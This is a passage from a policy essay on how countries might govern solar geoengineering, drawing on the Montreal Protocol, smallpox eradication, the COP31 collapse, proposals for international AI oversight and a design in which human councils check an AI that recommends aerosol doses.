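A world government that used AI to keep itself in power could be almost impossible to remove, which is a strong reason to look for alternatives. Alternatives already exist for cutting emissions. Elinor Ostrom argued in a 2010 paper that people need not wait for a global treaty, because action by cities, companies and households also brings local benefits. A city that replaces its diesel buses gets cleaner air whatever other cities do. Many separate decision-makers can also try different policies at once and copy the ones that work.

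### Polycentric governance and planetary subsidiarity

Ostrom thought the best size for a public agency depended on the work it did. In the 1970s she and her colleagues studied American police forces and found that small and medium-sized departments generally did better than large ones at patrolling and answering calls, but that crime laboratories worked better when a large area shared one.

The effects of SRM spread well beyond the countries that deploy it. If five groups of countries each add enough aerosol for 0.2 °C of cooling, because each considers that a cautious dose, the world cools by 1 °C. Each group would also learn little from its own experiment, because the other four would be changing the same climate. Polycentric governance could still work for research, measurement and crop insurance, but someone has to set the total dose.

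In *Children of a Modest Star* (2024), Jonathan Blake and Nils Gilman propose "planetary subsidiarity", under which each task goes to the smallest institution that can do it well. Global bodies would handle only matters that need global management, such as the atmosphere and pandemics, while national and local governments would keep the rest. For SRM, this means a global body would decide little more than the amount of cooling.

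Such a body would threaten freedom less than a full world government would, but it would still need the power to stop a great power's aircraft. The argument over the veto in the Baruch Plan suggests how reluctant great powers would be to grant that. The body's job could also grow. Setting the dose affects rainfall, so it may need to compensate farmers, and it would then need a say in how they insure their crops.

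The European Union has a procedure for resisting this kind of growth. If enough national parliaments object that a proposed law belongs at a lower level, the European Commission has to reconsider it. Parliaments reached that threshold three times between 2009 and 2016. The Commission withdrew one proposal and went ahead with the other two. A global body would need a stronger check, such as a court that could strike down its decisions.

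### How states protected the ozone layer

The countries that signed the Montreal Protocol had no government above them, but their incentives were unusually good. Official American estimates from the 1980s, reproduced in the economist Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), put the cost to the United States of cutting ozone-depleting chemicals at about 21 billion dollars. By the same estimates, the cuts would spare Americans harm worth about 1.4 trillion dollars, mostly from skin cancer, even if no other country joined in. That benefit is about 65 times the cost, whereas in the earlier example of ten countries, a country that cut its emissions got back only a fifth of what the cut cost.

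Other countries also had good reasons to join. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, so countries that stayed out risked losing suppliers and customers. From 1990 a fund paid developing countries' costs of switching. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. Members can also speed up the phase-out of chemicals the protocol already covers by a two-thirds vote, with majorities among both rich and developing countries. The decision binds even the countries that voted against it, although members have always reached consensus instead.

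The protocol has also kept working despite cheating. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. Scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. Outside scientists and diplomatic embarrassment were enough to curb the cheating, but it took more than five years.

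*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020), which draws lessons for AI regulation from earlier treaties, points out that the Montreal Protocol encouraged factories to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases. No authority had responsibility for both problems, and governments didn't agree to phase hydrofluorocarbons down until 2016.

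### How states eradicated smallpox

The World Health Organization ran its smallpox campaign during the Cold War and couldn't enter a country against its government's wishes. Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed the campaign in 1958, and the Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. An American, Donald Henderson, led the campaign in its final decade.

The United States and the Soviet Union could work together despite their rivalry because both wanted to eradicate smallpox. Rich countries also had a selfish reason to pay for vaccination in poor ones, since they had to keep vaccinating their own people while the disease survived abroad. By a widely quoted estimate, the United States has saved the equivalent of its entire contribution every 26 days since the disease disappeared. Cooperating on smallpox didn't make the two sides trustworthy in general. According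 to Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who later defected, the Soviet Union was secretly producing smallpox virus as a weapon.

An SRM programme would meet few of the conditions that made these two efforts work:

| Condition | Ozone protection | Smallpox eradication | SRM programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments want the same result | Mostly | Yes | No, they may want different temperatures |
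| Joining is better than staying out | Yes, because of trade and the fund | Yes, because vaccination can stop | Not for a country that dislikes the chosen temperature |
| The work comes to an end | Mostly, once factories have switched | Yes | Not for decades |
| Outsiders can detect a large violation | Yes, sometimes after years | Yes, because outbreaks spread | Yes, because it takes thousands of flights |

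A ban on SRM would resemble the Montreal Protocol more than a shared programme would. SRM360's *Navigating Plan C* estimates that only about ten countries have the aircraft and logistics for large-scale deployment, so a ban could work if those ten complied. No established industry would have to close down either. But a ban would offer nothing to a government that thought it needed cooling, whereas the Montreal Protocol gave its members substitutes for the chemicals they gave up.

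### What have governments agreed about SRM?

Governments have agreed on very little about SRM. According to SRM360, no international body has the authority to approve, regulate or prevent it. A 1977 convention prohibits changing the environment as an act of war, but it doesn't cover a country that says it is protecting its own harvests. In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity urged caution in a non-binding decision.

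Switzerland has twice made modest proposals on geoengineering to the UN Environment Assembly, and withdrew both after other countries objected. In 2019 it asked for an assessment of geoengineering and how to govern it. The main resistance came from oil producers, including the United States and Saudi Arabia, that didn't want a new route to regulation. In 2024 it asked for a group of scientific experts on SRM. A different group of countries, including the African Group, opposed this, largely because they thought an expert group would make SRM look respectable.

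African environment ministers have called for an international agreement not to use SRM. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, a campaign that academics launched in 2022, asks governments not to fund SRM, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents, deploy the technology or support it in international institutions. It argues that the world's current institutions can't govern SRM fairly or effectively. In the United States, legislators in 37 states have proposed bans or restrictions, and three states have approved them. These laws can keep aircraft out of a state's airspace, but aerosols released elsewhere could still affect the state.

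### Does precaution mean a ban or more research?

The most developed legal case for a ban appeared in November 2026, in an article by Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh and an international group of lawyers and scientists (summarised in University of Amsterdam, *Precaution means non-use*, 2026). They argue that precaution normally means stopping an activity until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable. For SRM, only a programme large enough to be dangerous could provide that evidence, so states should neither develop nor test it, though ordinary climate research could continue. They also reject the argument that SRM could "shave" the peak of warming above 1.5 °C, because SRM would leave the emissions in place and make them easier to continue.

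The claim about evidence is convincing for rainfall, because a dose small enough to be safe would change rainfall too little for anyone to detect within decades. It is less convincing for the basic physics of aerosols, where researchers still disagree by a factor of two. Releasing a few kilograms of particles and measuring how they clump together could narrow that disagreement without changing the weather. The lawyers' reading of precaution is also open to dispute. Under the 1992 UN climate convention, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone measures against serious climate damage. Supporters of SRM can argue that this applies to cooling as well, though its drafters had emissions cuts in mind.

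Supporters of research add that if a heatwave killed a million people, a frightened government might start spraying whatever the treaty said and however little was known about the particles. They argue that earlier research would make the spraying safer. According to the University of Amsterdam, a working paper that the UN Environment Programme published in May 2026 found that SRM is not a viable response at present but treated research under globally coordinated oversight as a prudent way forward.

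Opponents reply that research creates supporters for the technology, just as a company with investors, such as Stardust, would. A compromise would allow small experiments that are publicly funded and published, but prohibit patents and deployment. This wouldn't satisfy campaigners who want to stop the technology now, but it would leave governments better informed in an emergency without giving contractors a reason to want one.

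### COP31 and the limits of consensus

The annual UN climate conference, the main forum for climate diplomacy, showed its limits in the same month. COP31 ended in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November 2026, two days late. Hindustan Times' *No deal* reports that it was the first of these conferences since Copenhagen in 2009 to end without adopting its main political statement, the cover decision.

The draft Antalya pact at COP31 accepted that warming would pass 1.5 °C but didn't mention fossil fuels. According to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026), the European Union, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those that objected to it. Saudi Arabia and Russia had resisted stronger wording. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU for the collapse and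 write that many developing countries were willing to accept the text despite its weakness on finance. Delegates still adopted separate decisions on matters such as adaptation and climate finance.

The climate convention's members have never agreed on a voting rule, so they decide nearly everything by consensus. Chatterjee and Kung report that delegates at COP31 couldn't reach consensus on an agenda item about how to make decisions. Suppose each of 195 countries independently has a 99 percent chance of accepting a proposal. The chance that all of them accept it is only 14 percent. If it took two objections to block the proposal, its chance of passing would rise to 42 percent.

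Some organisations have adopted rules of this kind. A former OECD chief of staff, writing in IPS Journal, recommends the "consensus minus one" rule used for assessments under the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention. Under this rule, a country can't block a critical report about itself unless another country takes its side. The rule would not have saved the Antalya text, which had many opponents. An aerosol programme would need a decision on its dose every year, and a body of nearly 200 members that needed consensus would be very poorly suited to making it.

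### Who would check the AI?

A coalition that used AI to run part of a cooling programme would also need a way to check that AI, and countries outside the coalition would want to check it too. In September 2026 the heads of AI companies spoke at a UN Security Council meeting on the dangers of AI. The article in IPS Journal criticises the meeting for leaving open who is in charge if something goes wrong. It adds that, apart from governments, the only speaker from outside the industry was the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva where the panel published its first report in July. The panel assesses evidence but can't inspect a company or stop it from doing anything.

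Finland and Norway want stronger international oversight of AI. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), leaders from 20 countries, including those two, and the president of the European Commission ask companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model. They also ask UN members to consider founding a body that would write common standards, make it possible to check compliance, and call governments together once AI becomes dangerously capable. Norway's prime minister compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

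The proposal creates no agency and binds nobody, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes. The United States, China, Britain and France were missing from the original list of supporters. The article in IPS Journal later put the number of supporters at more than 20 countries besides Finland and Norway. In December 2026 Britain was preparing its own attempt. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, relaying a Politico report, describes Prime Minister Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's G20 presidency to negotiate an AI safety pact by November 2027. Few people knew what the pact would contain, and it would need American and Chinese approval.

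The United States and China, the two countries whose agreement matters most, have been talking to each other about AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the dialogue would meet by November. Before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue's aims included sharing ways to test advanced models and opening a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

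After the meeting, Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people should always take part in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this. By late November neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The dispute over computer chips also continued, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. A warning channel would be useful if an AI malfunctioned in one country's climate programme, but it would not give the other country the right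 to inspect the system.

### Should one agency govern AI?

Cihon and colleagues asked whether one global institution or many should govern AI. A single institution has more influence and saves small countries the cost of sending experts to dozens of meetings. The World Trade Organization (WTO) is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade restrictions for fear of breaking its rules. That influence is a drawback for planetary engineering. The Montreal Protocol relied on trade restrictions, and governments agreed to it eight years before the WTO opened.

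Central institutions are also slow to create and hard to change. In 1947, 19 countries negotiated a 26 percent cut in tariffs in eight months, but in talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut. An institution may need weak rules to get every country to join, because strict ones may put off the countries that matter most. If a single institution fails, its failure may discredit later attempts. But if there are several, powerful governments can choose whichever one suits them.

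Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body for governing AI could be better than many separate ones, but locking in a bad one could be worse. They expected fragmentation to persist for the time being, and as of 2026 it had. Their evidence comes from trade, health and environmental treaties, so it can't show how an AI agency would perform. For planetary engineering, a narrow body that certified AI controllers and inspected their settings would avoid some of the risk. Its authority could expire every ten years unless its members renewed it.

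### A divided system

The countries able to deploy SRM could also build a programme in which none of them had full control. Such a programme could separate the choice of target from measurement and operation. One version of its yearly cycle might look like this, with illustrative numbers:

1. A council of elected representatives sets a temperature target and a maximum dose for the next ten years.
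2. A measurement agency with its own budget and satellites publishes the latest temperatures and rainfall. At least two outside bodies keep separate records.
3. An AI recommends a dose, and a simple published formula calculates another.
4. If the two agree to within 5 percent, and the dose differs from last year's by less than 10 percent, the operating agency may go ahead. Anything larger needs approval from four of five groups of countries.
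5. The AI divides the approved dose among the aircraft. The size of the fleet and its tanks limits how much damage a faulty command could do.

This arrangement would give people time to decide on large changes while an AI handled routine ones. It would also make a coup harder, since whoever seized the aircraft would not control the satellites or the supply of particles. But some of the countries able to deploy SRM are not democracies. The council would have to accept representatives from China who were not freely elected, or operate without China.

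Members could make it harder to leave by depending on each other. On the International Space Station, the Russian section has provided most of the propulsion and the American section much of the electricity. The partners kept running the station together after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Similarly, one country could make the particles for an aerosol programme while others owned the aircraft. But a country that left could stop the programme, so the members would need stockpiles and spare aircraft to avoid a termination shock. More complete reserves would also make the members less dependent on each other.

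### Could AI help countries check each other and agree?

AI could help detect cheating by searching satellite images, flight records and air samples for signs of unannounced spraying. If it checked 200 countries every month and wrongly flagged an innocent one in 1 percent of its checks, it would produce 24 false alarms a year. If one country were cheating and the system caught it once, only one of that year's 25 alarms would be correct. That could create the kind of false suspicion that ruined the talks in the London war game. If the system checked only the ten countries able to deploy SRM, it would produce about one false alarm a year, and inspectors could investigate each alarm.

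Finding a violation doesn't mean anyone will act on it. The UN Environment Programme uses satellites, with help from AI, to find large leaks of methane, a greenhouse gas. By late 2024 it had sent about 1,200 alerts to governments and companies, and only about 1 percent had led to a substantive response. A year later the response rate was 12 percent. Most of these leaks come from equipment that its owners could repair cheaply. Getting a government to stop a programme it considers vital would be much harder.

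In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities tested a system called the Habermas Machine. Small groups of people in Britain wrote their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted several statements that the group might support, and another model predicted how each member would rank them. A voting method then picked a winner from the predicted rankings. The members criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it in response.

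Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and agreement within the groups was about 8 percentage points higher after the process. The effect is real but modest, and participants lost nothing by endorsing a statement, whereas Countries A and C would have to live with the temperature they agreed on. A system that looks for widely acceptable wording could also produce something like the Antalya draft, which avoided mentioning fossil fuels and failed partly for that reason.

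An AI mediator might do more good by finding trades. A and C could each tell it privately how much cooling they would accept and at what price, and it would reveal only whether a deal was possible. Both would still have a reason to exaggerate. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under broad conditions, no procedure can secure every worthwhile deal between two parties who keep their valuations private, unless an outsider pays part of the cost. A better AI could not remove this limit, but a fund like the Montreal Protocol's could provide the outside money.

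### Where a divided system could deadlock

Each extra approval required blocks some harmful changes and some useful ones. Suppose five groups of countries vote independently on a new dose, and each has an 80 percent chance of approving a good change and a 20 percent chance of approving a harmful one.

| Approvals needed | Chance that a good change passes | Chance that a harmful change passes |
|---|---|---|
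| 3 of 5 | 94% | 6% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 0.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.03% |

Requiring all five to approve a change would stop nearly every harmful one, but also two-thirds of the good ones. Real governments would sometimes vote for reasons unrelated to the climate. For example, one might withhold its approval until the others dropped a tariff.

The measurement agencies could also disagree. If one found that rainfall in West Africa had dropped 3 percent and another found no change, each side in a dispute would cite the figures that suited it. The members could agree beforehand to use the middle of three estimates. That would prevent a deadlock over the data, but they still wouldn't know which agency was right.

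Emergencies need their own rule because they leave no time for votes. After a large volcanic eruption, the operators should cut the dose at once, so the members could authorise that cut in advance. The members could also let the operators restore the old dose without a vote, and require one only to exceed it. If restoring the dose needed a vote, a few blocked votes could turn a temporary cut into a termination shock.

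The hardest choice is what happens when the members can't agree. If Congress doesn't fund the US government, parts of it shut down, whereas many other countries carry on with the previous year's budget. A cooling programme couldn't safely shut down, but carrying on could mean keeping either the dose or the temperature the same. With a fixed dose and quickly rising emissions, the planet would warm by about 0.06 °C a year, the rate in Kravitz and colleagues' simulation, so a five-year deadlock would add about 0.3 °C. Keeping the temperature the same would mean raising the dose every year without anyone voting for it.

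A country that wanted less cooling would therefore have a reason to prolong a deadlock if the default were to keep the dose the same, as would a country that feared further warming if the default were to keep the temperature the same. Governments would find it easiest to choose a fair default before the first flight, when they didn't yet know which side of the dispute they would be on.
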